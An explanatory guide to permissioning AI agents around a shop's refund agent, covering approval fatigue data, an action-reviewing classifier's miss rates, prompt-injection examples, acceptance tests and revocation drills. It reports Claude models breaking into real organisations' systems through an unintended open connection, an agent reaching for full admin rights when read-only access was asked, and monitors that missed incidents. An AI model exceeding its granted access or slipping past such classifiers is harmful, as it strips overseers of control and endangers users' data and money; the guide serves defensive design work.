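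A class can also have exceptions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run computing jobs. By default, an agent can edit files and run commands within the user's project, but it must ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The shop could likewise require the manager's approval for any refund to a card or account other than the one the customer paid with, whatever else she has allowed.

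## How well human approval works and how to make it work better

Tying a grant to exactly what the manager saw does little good if she approved it without reading it. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention as requests pile up, is the main argument against relying on people to check agents. Much of the data on it comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network.

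### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, put the figure at 97%. The company didn't say whether it counted the same way both times, so the rise doesn't show that users became less careful.

Even a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was inattentive. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 20 and approve the other 9,980, an approval rate of 99.8%. A reviewer who refused 3% of requests at random, without reading any, would approve 97% but let through about 19 of the 20 dangerous ones. To tell the two reviewers apart, somebody has to know which requests were dangerous.

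Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a special test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it.

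The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, a second model that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

These results call for caution. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of people. Those who click quickly get through more prompts, and they may have been careless from the start. Anthropic also gave no false-alarm rate for this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

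Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers are willing to let it run uninterrupted. Willison (2026) asked for more independent verification of the company's safety claims, though he accepted that constantly asking people to confirm actions doesn't keep them safe. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too wide for these flaws to reverse, at least for routine coding prompts.

### People do better when bad requests are common

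Two smaller studies show that the 13.6% figure isn't a general measure of human review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

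In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Some volunteers saw a short description of the action. Others saw the user's instructions and a statement of what the action would do, linked to the evidence for it.

| Study | Reviewers | Bad requests each person saw | Bad requests refused |
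|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 in a session that could exceed 50 prompts | 13.6% |
| Yan, asked about every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but people would plausibly look harder when every second or third request was bad. Dangerous requests are presumably much rarer in real work, so a real reviewer's situation is closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

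In the study by Hossain and colleagues, showing reviewers a plain log of the agent's work and the user's instructions raised refusals of bad requests to 67.5%. Stating the consequence as well raised refusals further, but that increase could be due to chance. With all this information, reviewers took a median of 33 seconds per decision, compared with 16 with the short description, and refused slightly more harmless requests.

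*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster but, as Hossain and colleagues note, also raised their false confidence.

### Careful people approve carelessly too

Approval fatigue affects careful people too, so training may not cure it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share was 61%.

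Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to account for because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

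Reviewers may not notice when their attention slips. In interviews with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users could describe paying less attention to an agent but didn't necessarily recognise it at the time. A reviewer's sense that they are reading carefully is therefore poor evidence of careful reading.

### What the classifier catches and misses

Claude Code's auto mode uses the classifier to approve or block actions. It has been the default for most users since August. In the version Anthropic described in March, some actions skip the classifier, including reading files and editing those inside the project. For the rest, a quick filter flags anything suspicious, and the model then reasons about the flagged actions before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. This makes it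 less likely to approve an action because of a misguided agent's arguments or a planted instruction.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the full process blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" is asking the agent to tidy a proposed code change, but hasn't authorised it to overwrite the code's history.

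*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because the classifier doesn't check file edits. The test used deliberately ambiguous tasks, so its overall rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. The unchecked file edits are a more general problem, because an agent can sometimes use them to do things it couldn't do with a command.

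Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. This is consistent with the experiment's result, but a model graded the harm, and people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work.

Another of the company's results supports the classifier less than it seems to. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with the permission checks switched off, so the models' own resistance explains most of the result.

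Willison describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. The instructions for testing a piece of software include an early step where the agent fetches some files with a program that secretly sends the user's data to an attacker. This would look like a normal part of the task to the classifier.

### Adding a person to a classifier

The table applies the rates from Anthropic's experiment to the earlier example of 10,000 requests, 20 of which are dangerous. "Both" means an action goes ahead only if the person and the classifier each allow it.

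| Who checks | Dangerous requests that pass, of 20 | Harmless requests stopped, of 9,980 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 17.3 | Unknown |
| The classifier alone | 2.2 | About 40 |
| Both, if their mistakes were independent | 1.9 | At least 40 |
| Both, with the overlap in the experiment | 2.1 | At least 40 |

The figure of 40 is based on the 0.4% false-alarm rate on staff's calls in March, which came from a different test of an earlier version of the classifier. If the classifier missed 17% of dangerous requests, as it did in March, it would let 3.4 through instead of 2.2.

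The third row comes from multiplying the two miss rates:

0.864 × 0.110 = 0.095

This is valid only if people are as likely to catch a command the classifier missed as any other command. In the experiment they were less likely to. People caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. The other 110 got past both, whereas about 100 would have if the mistakes had been independent. Some commands were probably hard for both people and software to catch.

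Adding an inattentive person to the classifier therefore prevents about one more dangerous action in every 90,000 requests. Where the person is placed in the process can matter more than whether one is included. Suppose the classifier checks everything and a person can overrule its blocks. In the experiment, people approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. At that rate, 17.4 of the 20 dangerous requests would go through, almost the same as with no classifier.

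That estimate is pessimistic, because the person would see only about 58 requests, each with a warning and about a third of them dangerous, and would probably look harder than the testers did. But it is still a reason to make some refusals final. Anthropic has done this for sending code or secrets outside the company, which the classifier should never approve. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

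### The dispute over human involvement

At a Washington conference on 21 October 2026, two American officials disagreed about how closely people should supervise AI agents (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He wants agents to do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

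Phogat's position is strongest for acts that are serious or hard to undo, where the Five Eyes agencies also want a person to decide. People often know things that the software doesn't, such as that a customer rang this morning to say the money had arrived. They can also stop an agent without understanding exactly what is wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watching agents use manipulative websites often ended a task because the agent did something unexpected, and so avoided manipulations they hadn't identified. But watching was tiring, and some people missed actions while switching between the agent's plan and its screen. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

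The arithmetic supports Rojas. At 33 seconds each, 10,000 decisions would take 92 hours. If the reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would still approve 17 of the 20 dangerous requests. Willison reaches a similar conclusion and wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Anthropic's answer is that a classifier can make most of these decisions. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the software chooses only within a scope that people have set, or can enlarge it. Let H be the set of actions that people have permitted, and C the set that the classifier would allow. A system could combine them in either of these ways:

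allowed = H ∩ C

allowed = H ∪ C

With the intersection, the classifier can only remove actions from what people permitted, so the harm from a mistake is still limited to H. With the union, the classifier can add actions, and one mistake could cause any harm that the agent's credentials make possible. The union therefore breaks the rule that only people may widen an agent's scope.

Claude Code can work either way, depending on how a company sets it up. According to its documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, rules that deny an action apply in every mode, and rules that require a prompt still apply in auto mode. A company can use such rules to set H. Without them, H may be everything the developer's own login can do, and the classifier is then the main safeguard against the agent using that access.

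In an incident at Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked the attempt, but organizations shouldn't rely on a classifier that misses one dangerous command in nine to control who gets administrative access. If the agent's login had lacked the power to grant that role, the attempt would have failed even if the classifier had missed it.

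Phogat and Rojas could probably both accept letting software handle routine calls within a scope that people set, with people approving every widening of it. They might still disagree about consequential acts within the scope. A company that issues thousands of small refunds a day can't have a person read each one, but it could let software choose among them if people have capped the total at an amount the company could afford to lose. The shop has 12 refunds and needs one decision, so it has no reason to leave that decision to a classifier.

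### Asking less often

Users who get too many approval requests may stop reviewing them at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to files by agents and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

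By June 2026, almost half of regular users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to let some commands run without asking for approval. Nearly all of those who wrote rules had some broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

Products often offer to stop asking once a user has approved something. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only have been tired. The shop should therefore leave the option to stop asking out of its approval screen.

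Letting users write their own rules doesn't necessarily help. In Yan's study, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with 60% for people who were asked about everything. When prompted about such an action, the group with rules approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the other group.

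It isn't clear why, but people who had written rules may have felt protected by them. Another group, which received only 10 prompts because a model had approved the other eight actions, blocked 54%. Cutting prompts from 18 to about 10 therefore had no visible benefit, although a session of a few minutes causes little fatigue. Neither result shows what would happen if a developer's prompts fell from 200 to 10.

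The better way to reduce requests is to use the narrow scopes described earlier to decide in advance which actions need no approval. Suppose fixed rules can safely allow 9,500 of the 10,000 requests, all harmless reads. The reviewer then sees only 500, which takes 4.6 hours instead of 92, and one in 25 is dangerous instead of one in 500. This certainly saves time, but it lets fewer dangerous requests through only if the reviewer uses some of that time to read more carefully.

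The shop has already made most of this saving. If its agent makes 150 calls to investigate the failed refunds, the manager doesn't have to approve any of them, because every read is within the agent's scope. Approving them at 33 seconds each would take her over 80 minutes.

### Reviewing plans instead of steps

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with plans, but they may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how much danger they catch.

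A plan can also reveal a problem that no single step does. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Following a planted instruction, the agent copies the full invoice records into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are approved and the file name is unremarkable, so somebody who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

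However, the planted instruction could arrive after the user has approved the plan. Approval then helps only if software holds the agent to the plan. The enforcement point should turn each approved plan into fixed rules and require a new decision for any departure from it. Some developers already want agents to check in when they depart from the plan. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of those who had intervened because an agent changed more than they requested wanted this, compared with 34% of the others.

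Planning together is already one of four kinds of oversight that Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) found in interviews with 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Approval at the start isn't enough for a long job. The coding agent Devin asks its user to review the plan and later the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Salerno and colleagues report that 48 people tried checkpoints partway through a task and confirmation at the end, and preferred the checkpoints, though this doesn't prove that they caught more mistakes.

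The shop's manager could approve a plan that covers only the investigation, then decide about the payments once the agent has listed them. Approving the plan on Monday morning shouldn't also approve 12 payments that nobody has identified yet.

### Planting test requests

A company can measure how well its reviewers work by occasionally showing them a request they ought to refuse, as Anthropic did. It is less certain that this makes reviewers more careful over time, and there seems to be no published trial of whether it does. It might, because bad requests would no longer be so rare, and a reviewer who had just approved a fake one would have a reason to slow down.

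Measurement takes more tests than one might expect. Suppose a reviewer has a miss rate m and catches all n planted requests. The chance of that happening is:

(1 − m)ⁿ

A reviewer who misses 45% of planted requests would still catch 5 out of 5 one time in 20. For 30 out of 30, the equivalent miss rate is about 10%. A manager who sees one planted request a month would need two and a half years to reach 30, so a small company can use the tests to spot somebody who approves everything, but they are of little use for comparing two careful people.

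Planted requests should vary in difficulty, because Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous and catching those is weak evidence that a reviewer would catch subtler ones. The shop could plant a request for a refund that the customer has already received, or for one to an account the customer has never used. The enforcement point should create the tests and make sure that no money is sent if one is approved. The agent should not be involved, or a hijacked one could pass off a real payment as a test. For the same reason, the manager should learn that a request was a test only after she has decided.

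### Limiting a reviewer's load

Reviewers caught 17% of dangerous requests early in a session but only 5% later, which suggests that they should stop well before their fiftieth request. Nobody seems to have tested a particular limit, though, and the fall may partly reflect differences between people. A limit also wouldn't make step-by-step approval reliable, because even at the early rate reviewers would approve about 17 of the 20 dangerous requests, compared with 19 at the later rate.

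A sensible limit depends on how long a proper decision takes. If the manager has ten minutes a day for approvals and each decision takes 33 seconds, she can handle 18. Harder requests should count for more, because a batch of 12 refunds takes longer to check than a request to read one more table, even though each is a single decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an approver has to keep track of the agent's plan, its current state and what it has already done, and that current interfaces don't help people do this.

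Once the manager reaches her limit, further requests should go to another qualified reviewer or wait until they expire unapproved. A hijacked agent could still use up her whole limit and block everyone else's work, so each job also needs its own limit.

Claude Code has a related safeguard that makes the user approve actions manually if the classifier blocks three in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the session ends. The shop should end the job whether or not the manager is present, because an agent that has just had 20 actions blocked is likely to send her many requests to review one after another.

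## Testing the two tiers and reviewing permissions over time

A rule that ends a job after 20 blocked actions helps only if the software counts the actions correctly. Every other limit on the agent also has to work correctly, so somebody has to test them all before the shop relies on them. The tester shouldn't be the person who built the system, and should write down what counts as a pass before starting. Surapani and colleagues recommend backing every answer about a deployment with evidence, such as a policy file, a log excerpt or a test result.

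### Six acceptance tests

| Requirement | What the tester does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| The system refuses forbidden calls | Tries every database operation outside the agent's scope, using the agent's credential | Every call fails, no data changes, and every attempt appears in a log |
| The system allows the calls the job needs | Has the agent repeat an old investigation whose answer is known | The agent finds the cause, and the system refuses nothing it needed |
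| The agent can't use the human tier | Tries each reserved power with the agent's identity | None of them takes effect |
| An expired grant fails | Uses a test grant one second before it expires and one second after, from the agent, a sub-agent and a queued job | The earlier calls work and the later ones fail |
| Revocation takes effect in time | Withdraws a permission while the agent is using it | The last successful call comes within 10 seconds |
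| The log is enough to explain an action | Gives a colleague one entry number, chosen at random, and access to nothing but the log | Within 30 minutes, the colleague correctly states what the agent did, for whom, under whose permission and with what effect |

The forbidden database calls are few enough to try them all. With 40 tables and four basic operations (read, add, change and delete), there are 160 combinations, and the agent may use three. That leaves 157 to try, plus a read of each of the 32 hidden columns in the three tables. A script can make all 189 calls in a couple of minutes. It should run on a copy of the system, once through the enforcement point and once by logging in directly, as in the earlier test of the database role. A few extra calls should try last month's refunds, the stored functions and a payment.

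Testing permitted calls is necessary because a system that refused everything would pass most of the other tests. Surapani and colleagues complain that studies almost never report the rate of false refusals.

To test the human tier, the tester tries to use the six reserved powers and choose approvers, both directly and through any indirect routes found in the permission graph. These tests should also run on a copy, since a failed test could delete real logs. Afterwards, the tester should inspect the permissions, rules and logs, because a change can go through even when the system returns an error.

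The expiry test includes a call before the deadline because a grant that never worked would also fail afterwards.

Surapani and colleagues' checklist has two questions that they think most deployments can't answer satisfactorily. The first is whether any permission depends on the model telling the truth about its intentions. The shop does well on this question because its rule compares only identities, tables, columns and times. The second is whether any two permitted tools could together disclose more than the job requires. The shop's agent can read 90 refund records and open tickets, so it could paste the records into a ticket that all the staff can see. Limiting tickets to a fault code and some log entry numbers would prevent this.

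### Revocation drills

Surapani and colleagues describe a test in which a user lets an agent query a database for an hour but withdraws the permission after 45 minutes. The agent's queries must succeed until then, and a query at minute 50 must fail, even if the agent has saved its credentials. The system must also handle a query that is already running when the permission ends.

That test could give the shop a false pass because its database credentials last five minutes. A credential issued just before minute 45 would expire just before minute 50, so the query at minute 50 would fail even if the revocation had done nothing. In the shop's drill, a script should instead keep making calls with the agent's credential while the tester measures the time from the revocation to the last successful call. At 2 calls a second, the 10-second limit allows about 20 more calls after the revocation.

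A read already running can finish, since the database cancels any query after five seconds. A payment in progress must end as paid or unpaid, and the log must show which.

The shop should repeat the drill every month, sometimes outside office hours, and judge the system by its slowest result. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises companies to test their procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. A drill of those procedures would start with an alert and include the time a person takes to find the right button.

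### What a clean result proves

The 189 database calls cover the whole list, so a clean result proves, without statistics, that the system refused all of them on the day of the test. But to learn whether planted text can get an extra payment onto the agent's list of refunds, the tester has to use a sample of complaints, because nobody can list every complaint a customer might write.

If the agent fails at a rate p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for reviewers and planted requests. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

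(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if there are no failures in n independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 clean trials, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or more, 300 clean trials in a row would happen at most about one time in 20. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299 as the exact minimum number of trials for a 1% limit.

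A limit of 1% may not be low enough, since an attacker can keep trying. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million. Kaur concludes that feasible tests can support claims about common failures, but that claims about very rare ones need other evidence. For the shop, that evidence is mainly the design, since the manager has to approve the refunds and the enforcement point pays only those she approved.

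The trials also have to be independent. Testing 10 planted instructions in 30 slightly different wordings each may be worth little more than 10 trials, for which the limit is about 26%. The complaints should resemble those the shop gets and be new to the developers, because an agent adjusted until it passes a particular set will pass that set again whether or not it has become safer.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the shop's tester reads only the agent's final answer, 300 clean trials may just mean that the tester missed the failures.

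One skilled attack can provide more evidence than many ordinary test prompts. In Kaur's illustrative example, the attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, while each ordinary prompt causes a failure once in 1,000 tries on an unsafe system and once in 2,000 on a safe one. A single failed attack is then as reassuring as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that cause no failure. The shop would probably learn more from paying a specialist to attack the agent for a day than from generating thousands of similar complaints.

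### Why the rule doesn't cover an attacker or a new model

The rule of three applies to cases that resemble those in the test and arrive at random, but an attacker chooses the case. If one wording in 1,000 fools the agent, a test of 300 wordings will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no test that ends at approval can rule out an attacker who behaves normally until then, so monitoring and the power to revoke access have to continue after approval. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents themselves may behave differently during an evaluation.

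When the shop replaces the model, the results of the 189 database calls still hold, because those calls didn't involve the model. But the 300 complaints tested how one model behaves, and a new version could respond differently to any of them. A more capable model may also find a route to wider access that the old one never tried.

### Testing the limits in the real environment

A limit in the settings may not work in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies. According to their prompt, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the test environment, had left the connection open. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular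 knew until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs in July.

Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs as they happened would have revealed the problem sooner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now requires a check of that configuration before every such evaluation.

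The shop should likewise test its firewall by trying to get through it. A script on the agent's own machine tries to reach a server the tester owns, and the firewall passes the test only if nothing arrives there. The script can also try to reach the database and the payment service without going through the enforcement point. The shop should run it in the live system before each job, because a copy of the system may have different network settings. For tests that could do harm in the live system, the shop can use a table of made-up records.

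Anthropic also wants the prompt to state limits as instructions rather than facts. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the barrier fails, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may lead the agent to treat real systems as simulated. Evaluators should confirm that the task is possible within its limits, since agents that can't reach their target often look elsewhere. The shop's test with an old investigation checks this.

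Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of runs that the review's first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A company can avoid such gaps by keeping a full list of its agents and where they run. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly comparing such a list with the agents that are running.

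Alarms need testing too. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen worked reliably, but the ones that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident Anthropic considers most worrying, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. An alarm based on the calls an agent makes doesn't have this weakness. The shop can test its own alarms by triggering each one and checking that it removes the right permissions.

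### Widening the scope in stages

A new agent should start with little access and get more only if it does well. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and evaluating it continuously to decide when to expand or reduce them. *The Read-Only Ratchet*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, proposes three stages, in which the agent reads, then suggests actions for people to approve, and finally carries out some actions itself. The agent advances based on evidence rather than elapsed time, and goes back a stage if it misbehaves. The shop's agent is at the second stage, where it suggests refunds.

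The idea is sound, but the evidence the post suggests is weak. It treats an approval rate above 90% as a sign that the agent understands its limits, but a reviewer who approves everything without reading it would produce the same rate. It also suggests promoting an agent after 30 days with no anomalies or attempts to exceed its scope. An agent that proposes 12 refunds a week makes about 51 proposals in that time. Even if all of them were right and independent, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 6%. They aren't independent, because the refunds in a batch usually depend on the same diagnosis.

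The shop should decide in advance how many checked results it needs, and have somebody compare each one with the payment service's records. Even after good results, a person has to decide whether to widen the scope.

### When to approve the agent again

An approval applies to a particular model, set of tools and task. If any of these changes, a person should approve the agent again.

| Change | What to do before approving |
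|---|---|
| A new model, or new instructions in the system prompt | Repeat the old investigation and the tests with planted text |
| A new or altered tool | Repeat the forbidden calls and redraw the permission graph |
| A new task | Write a new list of permissions, starting from none |
| New tables or columns in the database | Repeat the forbidden calls, including the new data |
| The person who granted a permission leaves | Have somebody else confirm the permission or end it |

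Surapani and colleagues suggest enforcing this by tying the agent's credentials to a hash of its model identifier, system prompt, tool list and memory. Any change makes the credentials invalid until somebody authorises the agent again, so nobody has to remember to start a review. But an agent's memory may change during every job, so including all of it would stop the agent constantly. The hash also wouldn't change if a provider altered a model without changing its name, which is a reason to use a fixed version if the provider offers one.

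Anthropic's experience with its training environments suggests that repeat checks find real faults. In April 2026, it stopped changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems such as misconfiguration and broken tasks. It put the flagged environments back into use only after fixing them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automatic warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The shop should therefore require a written reason for overruling a failed test.

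### Unused permissions and slow growth

At least once a quarter, somebody should compare the permissions the agent has with those it has used, according to the log. Software can remove the unused ones, but a person has to restore any that prove necessary. Some essential permissions are rarely used, such as access to a table that matters only in the January sales, so the reviewer should check a full year of records, if there is one, and make removed permissions quick to restore. People's accounts need the same review. In the months before the July disclosure, Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to customer data or to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

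Scope tends to grow through small changes that each look reasonable. Suppose somebody adds one column a month to the agent's 14. A reviewer who looks back one quarter finds three new columns and may see no reason to object, but after a year the agent can read 26 of the 46 columns. The reviewer should also compare the current scope with P(0), the scope people originally approved.

The log may show other signs that access has grown. A temporary permission that somebody renews every week has in effect become permanent, and a grant with no job number may have outlived its purpose. Access can also grow without any entry in the log, for example if an administrator changes the database role directly. To catch this, the reviewer has to query the database for the role's current rights and compare them with the log.

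The Australian Signals Directorate gives an example of what can happen without such reviews. An organisation checks a purchasing agent's broad permissions only when it first deploys the agent, and other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made every call. The agencies recommend auditing privilege changes regularly and having outsiders review the systems with the most access.

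### One quarter of the refund agent

Four measures cover most of what the shop needs to know. The results below are for an invented quarter in which the agent ran 52 investigations and made 7,800 calls. The database administrator renewed the agent's access each week, changing only the dates.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unused share of scope | Columns the agent never read ÷ columns it was allowed to read | 3 of 14 (21%) |
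| False refusals | Refused calls that the job needed ÷ all calls | 39 of 7,800 (0.5%) |
| Requests per task | Requests to people ÷ investigations | 33 in 52 (0.63) |
| Time to revoke | Slowest result in the monthly drills | 41 seconds, against a limit of 10 |

The three unused columns held discount codes, sales channels and delivery methods. Every column counts equally toward the percentage, so the reviewer should also look at what each contains. A single unused column of card numbers would matter more than these three combined.

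The 39 false refusals affected 13 investigations, or one in four, even though the rate of false refusals was low. In each, the agent needed two columns from a fourth table, which records every attempt to send a refund. The administrator granted temporary access all 13 times, after an average wait of 25 minutes, for a total delay of nearly five and a half hours. The enforcement point also correctly refused 21 calls for customers' email addresses, which no investigation needed. A quarter with no refusals could mean that the scope was too wide.

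The other 20 requests were for batches of refunds. The manager approved all of them, and a colleague who checked them against the payment service's records found no mistakes.

Two of the drills took 4 and 6 seconds. The third took 41 seconds, long enough for about 82 calls, because one of the enforcement point's two copies was still using an old permissions list.

The administrator removes the three unused columns immediately. She will not widen the agent's access until both copies of the enforcement point look up the current permissions on every call and the system passes three more drills. Then she will add the two columns from the fourth table to the agent's regular scope, limited to the same week's refunds. The agent will then be able to read 13 columns, one fewer than before, and should cause far fewer delays.

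The manager also asks whether the agent could start issuing refunds without her approval, since it has made no mistakes in 20 batches. The administrator says no, because that record is consistent with an agent that gets about one batch in seven wrong. The exact 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 14%, slightly below the 15% given by the rule of three. The manager continues to approve every batch.
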